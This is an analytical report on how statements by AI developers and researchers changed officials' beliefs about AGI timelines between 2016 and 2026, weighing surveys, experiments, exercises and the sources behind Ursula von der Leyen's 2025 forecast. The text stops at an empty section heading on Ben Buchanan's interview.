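# How AI developers and researchers changed officials' beliefs about AGI timelines

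## What officials believed, and how a change of belief can be shown

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly everything. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of capability, will arrive. In 2016 the US government expected AGI to be at least decades away. Between 2022 and 2026 many officials began to plan for it to arrive within years. Some of the evidence they saw came from frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models. Some came from researchers at universities, nonprofits and government institutes. A channel is a route by which a claim reached officials, such as a briefing, a product, an essay or a test.

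"Officials" here means heads of government, ministers, their advisers, legislators and agency staff. Their public positions are only a rough guide to what they privately believe, because ministers in parliament usually read out lines that a department has cleared, and advisers often say the most after they leave office.

### The words officials use

Definitions of AGI differ enough to move a forecast by years. The White House's National Science and Technology Council defined "General AI" in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) as a notional system at least as advanced as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The House of Lords' *AI in the UK* (2018), as quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *Can we build AI that doesn't turn on us?* (2018), defined AGI as "essentially intellectually indistinguishable from a human being". A machine that did all of a person's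 intellectual work in a plainly inhuman way would meet the American definition but arguably fail the British one.

By January 2026, a British legislator was using an AI developer's definition of AGI. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), a copy of the parliamentary record, he says Google DeepMind's paper on AGI has the best definition available. The paper sorts AI into five levels, from "emerging" (about as able as an unskilled person) to "superhuman" (better than every person), and rates narrow systems separately from general ones. It rates AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as superhuman, but only as a narrow system. In December 2025, the US Congress used the term without defining it. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense law, requires the Pentagon to set up a committee on AI that could "approach or achieve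 artificial general intelligence", but defines only "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem".

Since September 29, 2026, a US official's use of the phrase "super intelligence" has not by itself been evidence that he expects AGI soon. On that day President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*. The definition quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* covers exactly the systems that an existing statute calls AI, meaning machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people set. This includes systems as ordinary as a bank's fraud filter. Trump also claimed in the order, reprinted in Hindustan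 Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, that today's best systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", but that claim is about present capabilities.

### The 2016 baseline

The National Science and Technology Council's 2016 report is also the best record of what officials believed before the change. The council's Committee on Technology wrote that General AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". In their covering letter of October 12, John Holdren, President Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, his chief technology officer, wrote that machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years.

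The committee attributed this view to the "current consensus of the private-sector expert community" and added that it concurred. In a footnote, it gave the range of expert opinion, which ran from 2030 to centuries away. Because 2030 was only 14 years away, some experts cannot have shared the consensus. The footnote cites no survey or test. Against the early dates, the committee pointed to the field's record of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took forty years.

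So the longer timeline officials held in 2016 also rested on industry opinion, and they had no independently grounded forecast for companies to talk them out of.

The committee had data showing rapid progress. In a well-known image-recognition contest, the best AI error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, compared with 5 percent for people, and the pace surprised experts. The committee took this as progress in narrow AI and saw "a broad chasm" between narrow and general AI. Someone who thought the chasm was narrower could have used the same data to support a shorter timeline.

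The committee concluded from the long timeline that worries about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Whether or not the worries were justified, it thought the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near to medium term. It should address today's security, privacy and safety risks, and fund research on the later ones. That argument depends on AGI being distant, and would be much harder to make if AGI were three years off. British legislators came to a similar view in 2018. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), a critical post from a think tank, quoted the Lords committee's judgment that AI's real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature" than superintelligent machines.

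### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

An official may believe that AI is dangerous now, that it could one day be catastrophic, or that AGI will arrive by a certain date. The Trump administration's course in 2026 is a good reason not to take any one of these beliefs as a sign of the other two, as people often do.

In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (*Federal Register*, 2026). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order directed agencies to harden federal systems against AI-enabled risks and treated AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. Heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reported that the framework for developers was voluntary. By October the administration was considering legal requirements.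 Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that its charter proposed examining whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and hacking incidents. Clayton told an interviewer that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for it, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

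That is a hardening view of present danger. The belief about catastrophe did not move with it. In early December iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report, had Trump still rejecting the fear that AI could escape human control and insisting that nobody can hold its development back. As for the date, nothing in these measures requires one. An AI agent that breaks into a website does so today, however far off AGI may be. (Policy is an imperfect guide to belief here as well: an administration might tighten reporting rules simply because voters want it.)

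According to an Associated Press report that WPXI carried in early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI development a national emergency and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, because many knowledgeable people say "we cannot control" the technology. His position reflects a belief that AI could be catastrophic. He may also expect superintelligence soon, but his position does not depend on that, since a permanent ban would make as much sense for a danger thirty years away.

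### Official positions, 2016 to 2026

Few officials have committed themselves to a date. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, came close when he said the administration had prepared for something that would arrive after its time in office, in Ezra Klein's New York Times interview *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* (2025). British ministers left the question open. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), another copy of the parliamentary record, includes what reads as the government's reply, though it is printed under a questioner's name. It says that whether superintelligence is achievable at all is a matter of "ongoing debate". A week later, Lord Tarassenko asked for an expert commission on progress toward superintelligence, and Lord Leong answered for the government (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

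| Date | Official or body | Position | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2016 | US National Science and Technology Council | General AI is at least decades away | National Science and Technology Council |
| Apr 2018 | House of Lords AI committee | AI's real risks are more mundane than superintelligence | The Entrepreneurs Network |
| By Jan 2025 | Biden White House, in Buchanan's account | AGI is coming, after this administration | *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming* |
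| May 2025 | Ursula von der Leyen, European Commission president | AI will approach human reasoning in 2026 | Her speech on the EU budget |
| Dec 2025 | US Congress | The Pentagon must study paths to AGI and report by January 31, 2027 | U.S. Congress |
| Jan 2026 | UK government (apparent speaker) | Whether superintelligence is achievable is under debate | Westminster Brief |
| Feb 2026 | Lord Leong, for the UK government | An "evidence-led approach" to the "potential emergence" of advanced AI | Westminster Brief |
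| Jun 2026 | President Trump | AI is a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack | Congressional Research Service |
| Sep 2026 | President Trump | Agencies must call AI "super intelligence" | MeriTalk |
| Oct 2026 | Jay Clayton | Developers must answer for harm their systems do | MeriTalk |
| Dec 2026 | Senator Sanders | AI is a national emergency; ban superintelligence for good | WPXI |
| Dec 2026 | President Trump | No fear of losing control; no slowing down | iDNES.cz |

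Only the council, Buchanan and von der Leyen comment on when AGI might arrive. The other positions concern danger, control or preparation, and counting them all as short timelines would overstate how much officials' beliefs have changed. For example, Congress told its Pentagon committee to look at AGI "across multiple time horizons", which suggests that it wanted a plan but had no forecast of its own.

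### What would show that a channel changed a belief

Suppose an official hears a briefing by a company's chief executive and later says that AGI is near. Five kinds of evidence bear on whether the briefing changed the official's belief, and some are much stronger than others.

The most useful evidence is a before-and-after measure, in which someone asks officials before a briefing when they expect AGI, then asks the same officials again afterward. Only this kind of evidence records the change itself. Other events between the two answers could also change officials' beliefs, so answers given an afternoon apart are much stronger evidence of the briefing's effect than answers given a year apart.

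In a randomized comparison, researchers randomly choose which officials receive a message, then compare the two groups' answers. This is generally the better method for establishing cause, and a study that also measures beliefs beforehand is better than either design alone. Randomized comparison ranks second here because researchers can usually randomize only a short text they wrote themselves, not the dinners between presidents and chief executives whose effect is in question.

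The next kind of evidence is a cited source. When Lord Tarassenko asked for his commission, he cited the second International AI Safety Report, a review by about 100 experts, and its finding that capabilities were improving faster than anticipated. The citation proves that the evidence had reached him and that he was willing to base a public request on it, but not that he had previously believed otherwise. People and their staff also collect citations for views they already hold.

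An official can say directly what changed their mind, which a citation cannot show. But their account depends on memory and candor. Buchanan was looking back from outside government, when any former adviser would prefer to have foreseen what happened. Notes or an email from the time would deserve more weight than an account given to a journalist afterwards.

Timing alone is the weakest evidence of influence and probably the most common. On a Sunday in November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. The same day, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and said it "can't wait until 2027". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported that Wang's post had sparked renewed demands of this kind. The post may well have prompted her to write, but she asked how "many more" engineers and scientists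 would have to give warnings, so her concern evidently predated it. The same caution applies to Trump's June order, which followed Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, because the sequence alone does not establish a link.

### Four grades of independence

Whether a channel changed a belief is a separate question from whether anyone outside the companies had checked the information that came through it. A four-step scale helps to keep track of the answers.

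Grade 1 is a government's own test. Heise online reported that, under the June 2026 framework, the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Treasury were to develop a secret benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring models, and the NSA was to run new models through it. The government would choose the tasks and score the answers itself, but because the benchmark is secret, nobody outside could check its work.

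Grade 2 is outside analysis of data that developers do not control. The image-recognition figures in the 2016 report are Grade 2 because academics ran the contest, chose the pictures and counted the errors, and anyone could read the results.

At grade 3, outsiders do the analysis but need a developer's access or data. Outlook India's *Beyond Human Intelligence* describes a case from late 2026. Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had improved a bound connected with the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem about prime numbers, from 41.6 to 67.2 percent. Two mathematicians examined the result, which also has a proof that a computer can verify. The case is grade 3 if neither mathematician worked for Anthropic. Outsiders could check that the mathematics was right, but they would still depend on the company to know how much of it the model did unaided.

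Grade 4 is the developer's own claim. One example is Wang's post declaring that "Superintelligence is arriving," which TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quoted at length. Another is the announcement by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, that he believed he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The proof was still unverified when Common Dreams reported the announcement. The scale ranks evidence by who could have caught an error, so a grade 4 claim may still be true and a grade 1 test may still be a bad test.

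It also ranks evidence about what AI can do, whereas a timeline predicts when AGI will arrive. No agency can get that date by testing a model in 2026. Somebody has to infer it from the measured ability, and the inference can be weak even when the measurement is excellent. The 2016 committee had grade 2 data on image recognition, but for its estimate of "at least decades" it relied on the opinion of private-sector experts, which is closest to grade 4.

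## Surveys, experiments and exercises with officials

Researchers have come close to measuring how officials' AGI timelines change. They surveyed local officials before and after ChatGPT's release, emailed thousands of state legislators, and ran exercises in which players advised a president on a company's claim to have built AGI. But they measured support for regulation, clicks on links, and forecasts of who will build advanced AI, rather than when officials expected AGI. What each study can show about timelines therefore depends a good deal on its details.

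### Local officials in 2022 and 2023

In October 2020 CivicPulse, a nonprofit that surveys local and state officials, asked 690 local US officials about AI, and 555 finished the survey. Horowitz and Kahn (2021), in *What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption*, used the answers to study support for particular uses of AI, such as autonomous vehicles and surgery. Approval varied widely by use. The questions were about a set of tools, so they provide no baseline for what officials thought about AGI.

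*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) came closer to recording a change in officials' views. CivicPulse surveyed 524 elected officials for the study between April 1 and May 29, 2022, and another 504 between May 9 and June 20, 2023, asking the same substantive questions both times. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, roughly halfway between the two surveys.

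CivicPulse drew random samples from its list of officials with public contact details, limited to those serving counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. About 63 percent of the respondents served municipalities. Random sampling kept the researchers from picking whoever was easiest to reach, but officials still decided for themselves whether to answer, and the article's main text gives no response rate. The researchers instead compared the places respondents served with those local officials serve in general. In 2022 the median county official in the sample served 42,360 people, against 25,750 for all county officials, and the sample also leaned toward more Democratic areas. These gaps are fairly modest, but the comparison doesn't show whether officials with strong views on AI were more likely to respond, and there were presumably more such officials by the summer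 of 2023.

| Officials who thought that | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI (all) | 56% | 74% |
| The government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| The government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect on the US until 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

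Because the two waves reached different people, they can't show how many individuals changed their minds. But a different mix of parties can't explain the rise in support for regulation. The 2023 sample was slightly more Republican (59 percent, up from 55), and Republicans favor regulation less, so the change should have lowered support. Hatz and colleagues also used a statistical model to adjust for party, age, education and several local characteristics. The estimated rise among Democrats was 0.37 points on a five-point scale, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.57. The estimated rise among Republicans was about 0.28 points larger, but that difference narrowly misses statistical significance.

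It is less clear whether officials also became more pessimistic about AI's effects. A preprint that Hatz and colleagues posted in January 2025 shows a 20-point jump in the share expecting AI's overall effect until 2100 to be negative, but the published article leaves that question to a supplement. Both versions also cover 17 specific effects between 2025 and 2050, such as those on jobs, surveillance and the risk of war. Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change in any of them and concluded that expectations "do not appear to have shifted" after ChatGPT, which seems at odds with the 20-point jump.

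The full results in the preprint partly resolve the conflict. For six of the 17 effects (jobs, incomes, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation), the 95 percent interval for the change excludes zero, and all six moved toward pessimism. None remained significant after the authors corrected for testing so many questions at once. That correction is good practice, but, as the authors acknowledge, it also makes real changes easier to miss. The results also depend on how "don't know" answers are treated. The authors scored them as neutral in the main analysis. When they instead treated them as missing and estimated them statistically, officials in 2023 expected significantly fewer benefits for the country, and significantly more harms, than officials in 2022. (The authors write that officials could not choose "don't know" on the national questions, but also report that 24 percent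 did so on the risk of a great-power war.) On balance, officials probably did become more pessimistic, and the published conclusion seems too strong.

The researchers describe no survey question about when AGI would arrive. They chose the dates in the questions themselves, 2025 to 2050 for specific effects of AI and 2100 for its overall effect. Across the two waves, 83 percent of officials expected AI to increase surveillance, 69 percent expected more misinformation, and 56 percent expected a greater risk of a great-power war. All three could easily happen without AGI. An official who moved from "positive" to "negative" between 2022 and 2023 may have come to expect AI to advance faster, or only to do more harm.

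The closest question to one about timing was whether the official's local government would have to make decisions about AI "in the next few years". About 57 percent thought this unlikely and 34 percent thought it likely. These answers don't show that officials had long timelines, since someone could expect AGI within five years and still doubt that a township of 3,000 people would ever vote on it. Perhaps more usefully, 54 percent said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI, and many of these officials may have had no timeline to change.

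### Why the survey cannot isolate ChatGPT

By the time the 2023 survey opened, OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, Microsoft had added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Google had launched Bard. Prominent warnings followed while officials were still answering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to the Senate in mid-May, and researchers and executives published their joint statement on extinction risk at the end of the month. Hatz and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out other simultaneous influences".

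To separate the effect of ChatGPT from the rest, they would have needed a group of officials who had not heard of it during the same six months, and no such group existed. They could in principle have used the dates of the responses to compare officials who answered before the warnings with those who answered after them, although the groups would have been small and early responders may differ from late ones. The distinction matters because officials could try ChatGPT for themselves, whereas with a warning they had to trust whoever gave it.

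The paper also notes that six months may have been too short for officials to revise their views fully, in which case the survey understates the eventual change. But attention to AI was unusually high in those weeks, so some of the change may have faded later. A third survey would have been needed to find out.

One part of the survey tested for a causal effect. Before asking about AI's effect until 2100, the researchers prompted a randomly chosen group of officials to think about children born in their community today, some of whom might be alive in that year. Those officials gave answers 0.12 points more positive on a five-point scale, with a 95 percent interval from −0.03 to 0.27, so the prompt may have had no effect. This suggests that inviting officials to look further ahead does little by itself. The prompt contained no information about AI, so the result doesn't show whether evidence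 would have changed their answers. The same design would have tested beliefs about timelines directly if the researchers had shown officials a chart of AI progress and asked what year they expected AGI.

The researchers worked at universities and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization, and filed their analysis plan before looking at the results. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for work on long-run risks including those from AI, paid for the data collection. The study was more independent than a poll by an AI company, although its funder cared whether officials worried about AI.

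### What made legislators' offices click

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports a field experiment from late 2021. The researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Each email contained a story about AI, expert information about AI, or, as a control, background on the think tank. It also framed AI as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers randomly assigned each office one of the six resulting versions.

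In a post for the London School of Economics' blog on American politics, Schiff and Schiff give examples of what legislators read. One story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police arrested because of a facial recognition error. The expert version offered neutral facts and a fact sheet. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar about AI that December, and the researchers counted link clicks, registrations and attendance.

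Expert information raised engagement by 28 percent over the control, and stories by 34 percent (the blog post rounds the latter to 30). These increases are relative, so if 100 in every 1,000 control offices had engaged, stories would have raised the number to 134. The ethical framing did as well as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

The comparison with the control slightly favors both kinds of content, because the control email linked to the think tank's website while the others linked to a story or a fact sheet. Many people who would open a story about a wrongful arrest would never open an organization's "about us" page, so some of the increase may reflect what the emails linked to. The comparison between stories and expert information is fairer because both gave the reader something of substance, and the difference between them was small.

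A click also doesn't show what a legislator believes. A staff member may have clicked without the legislator ever seeing the email. A legislator who clicked may have read the fact sheet and disagreed with it, or found that it confirmed what they already thought. Someone who deleted the email may have been persuaded years earlier. Schiff and Schiff write in the blog post that stories were "at least as persuasive" as expert information, but they measured only whether people wanted to look. To measure persuasion, they would have had to ask legislators afterward what they believed, ideally including those who ignored the email, since people who open such emails are unlikely to be typical.

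The emails, as described in the paper, were not about AGI either. They dealt with trade rivalry and a facial recognition error, which are present-day AI issues, and the experiment took place a year before ChatGPT. It is indirectly relevant to timelines. If stories and expert information attract about equal attention, someone with a vivid account of AGI arriving soon may reach officials as easily as someone with careful measurements, regardless of who is right.

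Schiff and Schiff also found that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged more. So did legislators from states that had not yet passed laws on AI, perhaps because they had more to learn and fewer settled views. It is unclear how far this applies to ministers and White House advisers, since a president who invites a chief executive to dinner is already willing to listen, unlike a legislator who receives an unsolicited email from a think tank.

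### Judging a company's claim to have reached AGI

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which players had to decide whether to believe that AGI was near or already here. RAND, a nonprofit research organization, ran the scenario, "Two Moonshots", six times as part of a series about the day after AGI. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the players discussed options their simulated staffs had prepared, then recommended a course of action to the president.

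At the start, US intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In a later update, a leading American AI company had passed a performance threshold that it claimed represented AGI, and it wanted direct government support. On the four-step scale of independence, the company's announcement was a grade 4 claim from a party that stood to gain from being believed. The Chinese program posed a similar problem, because its 12-month schedule made sense only if AGI was that close.

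The players recognized that they had to judge whether these technical claims were true. They wanted the government to understand frontier AI better, at home and abroad, and to be able to assess quickly whether reaching AGI first would give a lasting advantage. In effect, they were asking for grade 1 evidence. They also discussed helping the companies with capital investment, looser energy regulation and access to sensitive or even classified data. These policies would benefit developers if the claims were true.

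How urgently players wanted to act depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first to reach AGI would gain a decisive lead favored aggressive action that bypassed the government's normal procedures. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it. Even if an agency had confirmed that the company's model had passed its threshold, players would therefore still have disagreed about whether it was AGI and how quickly they had to respond.

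The exercise is weaker evidence about changes of belief. RAND's summary refers to the players only as "participants", so it is unclear whether they included officials, and it reports no measurements of their timelines before or after. The scenario also supplied the 12-month program and the claim to AGI, so players had to take them seriously whatever they believed. Several hours on such a scenario might well make short timelines feel more plausible, but it might equally leave players with more doubts about company announcements.

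### Forecasts before and after a discussion

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes a workshop that recorded participants' forecasts before and after they saw new information. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours. The organizers had invited 26 people, choosing them for their expertise and forecasting records. Between them, the policy experts had previously worked in the Defense Department, an Energy Department laboratory, the CIA, the intelligence community's research agency IARPA, and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies. People with government experience were a minority of the group, and probably none of the participants was a serving official.

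The participants forecast who would build advanced AI. The organizers defined a system called AIR-10, which would make leading teams' research on AI algorithms ten times faster, and told participants to assume that it first appeared in the United States by the end of 2035. They then asked for the probability that a project led by the US government would build and acquire it. Because the question assumed that AIR-10 would appear by 2035, the answers don't show how likely participants thought that was. The final average was 34 percent, with 28 percent among the forecasters and 40 percent among the policy experts. The average 90 percent interval ran from 11 to 61 percent.

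Participants first gave their forecasts and reasons in private, then saw everyone else's under pseudonyms. Next, the organizers showed them data on 35 past American innovations, including general-purpose technologies and earlier AI systems, and the share that came from government-led projects. That share ranged from 23 percent for past AI developments to 78 percent for very expensive projects. A facilitator from RAND then led a discussion, and participants made their final forecasts.

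The organizers concluded that all this had little effect, citing an R² of 0.9 between the initial and final forecasts. R² is the share of the variation in final forecasts that a straight-line fit on the initial ones can predict. The high value shows that people who started high relative to the others mostly finished high. It doesn't on its own show that forecasts barely moved, because R² would have been 1 if every participant had raised their forecast by 20 percentage points. The better evidence for small changes is the organizers' separate observation that the updates were fairly small on average. The average width of participants' intervals went from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points, so they did not become more certain either.

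Eight of the eleven participants wrote that the data on past innovations had led them to raise their forecasts. But the group still finished far below 59 percent, the probability the organizers' statistical tool gave if all five categories of innovation counted equally. They may have had good reasons to stay lower, since modern AI has mostly come from private companies and several participants thought the government would prefer to leave it to them.

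Four participants gave short timelines as a reason for forecasting that a government-led project was less likely. They argued that AIR-10 might arrive within several years and that governments are slow to organize such a project. Nobody measured how confident they were in that timeline or where they had got it.

The local officials' answers changed a great deal in a year, while the workshop participants' answers changed little in an afternoon. Expertise may explain part of the difference, since more than half of the local officials felt poorly informed about AI and the workshop's participants had all researched or worked on AI development or acquisition. Schiff and Schiff's finding about states without AI laws fits this explanation. But the evidence may matter just as much, because the local officials had seen a year of striking new products and public warnings, while the workshop offered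 historical analogies and three hours of conversation. An expert who was unmoved by the history of the atomic bomb might still have been moved by a new model that could do their job.

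## Sources officials gave for saying AGI was near

None of these studies asked officials where their timelines came from. The source is on record for a few public statements, either because the speaker named it or because someone pressed a government to name it. The most complete record is for two sentences in a speech about the European Union's budget.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

On May 20, 2025, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told a conference on the EU's next long-term budget that when governments negotiated the current one, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". The Commission now expected this "already next year", meaning 2026 (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025).

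She was arguing that the EU, which commits 90 percent of its budget in advance, needs more room to respond to things nobody can predict, such as floods, heatwaves and new technologies. AI was her example of how quickly a long-term plan can go out of date. Her argument depended little on the forecast itself, because it only requires forecasts of AI to be unreliable. It would work just as well if human-level reasoning were ten years away.

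She had made nearly the same forecast three months earlier, but attributed it to others. "Some expect models that will approach human reasoning within a year's time," she said in Paris in February, in her *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*. By May, "some expect" had become "we expect", which made the forecast the Commission's own. She may have changed her mind, or a speechwriter may have cut a qualification to save words. Either way, the change matters to anyone relying on the statement, because listeners can discount what "some" people expect, but a forecast by the Commission suggests that someone there has checked it.

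### What the Commission disclosed

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, asked the European Commission for the documents behind the forecast and got an answer about three months later. According to L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech* (2025), an Italian news report, the Commission cited its own departments' professional knowledge, the scientific literature and four people. The four were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Yoshua Bengio, a University of Montreal professor who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor.

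The statements by Amodei and Altman are grade 4 evidence because they are developers' own claims. Huang's forecast belongs in the same grade. His company mainly supplies the developers, but he also profits when people expect rapid progress, and no outsider had checked his forecast. Bengio's opinion doesn't really fit the scale, because he doesn't run an AI company and an expert's opinion is not an analysis of data. Nobody can grade the departments' knowledge or the literature without knowing which staff and papers the Commission meant.

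*AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), a Czech blog post, reproduces part of an open letter from the scientists who later objected to the speech. They told von der Leyen they understood that she had "relied on the statements of" Amodei, Huang and Altman. The passage doesn't mention Bengio, the departments or the literature. Because the Commission also named Bengio, the charge that it simply repeated marketing is weaker, though the other three experts it named ran companies with a financial interest in predictions about AGI.

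It is also unclear when the Commission compiled its list. It answered the ICCL months after the speech, and the ICCL said at least one link in the answer came from ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. The group complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the conduct of EU institutions. A Commission spokesperson replied that staff use AI in their daily work, always with human oversight.

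The link raises the possibility that staff looked for support only after the ICCL asked for it, though using ChatGPT to find a page doesn't make the page wrong. If so, the list shows what the Commission thought could defend the forecast, and what originally persuaded von der Leyen is still unknown. Drafts of the speech or emails from before May 20 would be much better evidence of that.

The 2050 figure is even harder to trace. Von der Leyen gave no source for it, and by "we" she could have meant the Commission, the governments that negotiated the budget in 2019 and 2020, or experts in general. The date was reasonable at the time, since the American committee of 2016 reported expert opinion ranging from 2030 to centuries away, but that doesn't show that anybody in Brussels was planning around it. Unless someone finds the figure in a document from those negotiations, the apparent jump of 24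 years is weak evidence of how far the Commission's beliefs moved.

### The scientists' objection

On November 10, 2025, 73 scientists from Europe, the UK and North America asked von der Leyen in a letter to withdraw her statement, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). A week later, more than 200 people had signed, according to Shrishak and Birhane's *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025). Shrishak, who works for the ICCL, was himself a signatory. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* lists computer science, cognitive science, psychology, ethics and sociology among the signatories' fields. Many of them probably had no special expertise in forecasting AI, but objecting to a source's conflict of interest doesn't require it.

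The letter's signatories attack both the forecast and its sources, and their case against the sources is strong. They wrote that the executives' claims were "manifestly bound with their financial imperatives", and that the Commission had repeated them without independent scientific verification. They also worried that the Commission's staff would become worse at judging AI companies' claims just as they began to regulate those companies. Executives know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, so their forecasts are worth hearing, but an official who repeats one should say whose it is, as von der Leyen had done in Paris.

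The case against the forecast is weaker. The signatories called her statement "inaccurate" and contrasted the executives' claims with "empirical evidence and formal proof", but no technology forecast has a formal proof, including a forecast that AGI is far away. According to CADE's summary, the signatories also said that no empirical data supported predictions that human-level reasoning was imminent.

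In the months around the letter, Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025) reviewed about 300 works for *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a report from RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations. They compared expert surveys, forecasting platforms and quantitative models, then asked whether a shortage of compute, data or better algorithms would plausibly stop progress. They concluded that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or earlier, with substantial uncertainty. They defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people at most economically useful cognitive work. This is a much higher bar than to "approach human reasoning", so their window neither contradicts nor supports von der Leyen's date of 2026. Still, the Commission could have quoted an outside analysis of whether progress was fast instead of quoting the executives.

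### Whether the forecast came true

A badly sourced forecast can still turn out right. Negele and Juijn's review reported that by late 2025, AI systems had performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, ranked among the world's best competitive programmers, and beaten doctors on some tests of diagnosis. They also invented facts, failed to notice a fourth stripe on an Adidas logo, and could not reliably run a small vending machine business. Those failures are weak evidence about later models. By late 2026, mathematicians were examining an unreleased Claude model's result on a question connected with the Riemann hypothesis.

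Whether this counts as approaching human reasoning depends on which abilities count. In mathematics and programming, the forecast had arguably come true early. Someone who thinks human reasoning includes managing a shop for a month without supervision would want to see that too. Von der Leyen's forecast was loosely worded, and as worded it has held up better than the signatories' word "inaccurate" suggests. But one vague forecast that turned out roughly right is little evidence that her sources forecast well, and the events of 2026 don't mean the Commission had better reason to trust them in May 2025.

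The Commission did not defend the forecast in its reply. According to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, a spokesperson said the Commission was not predicting human-level AI in 2026, only that progress was "moving faster than older forecasts suggested", and that responsible planning means preparing for different scenarios. This position is sensible and fits the argument for a flexible budget, but it is also a retreat. Von der Leyen's claim about what the Commission expected in 2026 was weaker than the one the spokesperson denied, and the spokesperson did not say whether the Commission still stood by hers.

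The claim became stronger as others repeated it. MLex reported that she said AI would "reach" human-level reasoning, when she had said "approach". In *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence*, Combs described her words as a statement about superintelligence, which she never mentioned in the speech. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, quoted her in a discussion of AI and jobs to show that progress had surprised even senior policymakers. The quote is reasonable evidence of what policymakers thought, but a reader could easily take it as further confirmation that AI was advancing quickly, when the forecast may have come from the same executives whose claims it seemed to confirm.

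### What depended on it

Shrishak and Birhane argue that such speculation has a cost. They point to the EU's aim of tripling its data center capacity within five to seven years, and to Ireland, where data centers used 22 percent of the country's electricity in 2024. They also cite the nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, but a forecast from 2025 can't have caused those payments. The data centers are a better example, though the EU had other reasons to want them. When von der Leyen announced in Paris that she aimed to mobilize €200 billion for AI investment, she argued mostly that Europe should apply AI in its industries. That would be worth doing even if AGI never arrived, so she would probably have asked for much the same amount without the forecast.

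A year later, the Commission still had limited ability to check companies' claims for itself. In May 2026, OpenAI had offered it access to its new model, but the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without yet discussing access, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). The Commission says its AI Office has also brought together an Expert Forum on Frontier AI and published the full list of members. This is better than citing the "professional knowledge" of unnamed departments, because outsiders can look up the members and see who has a stake in the answer.

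### Ben Buchanan's interview

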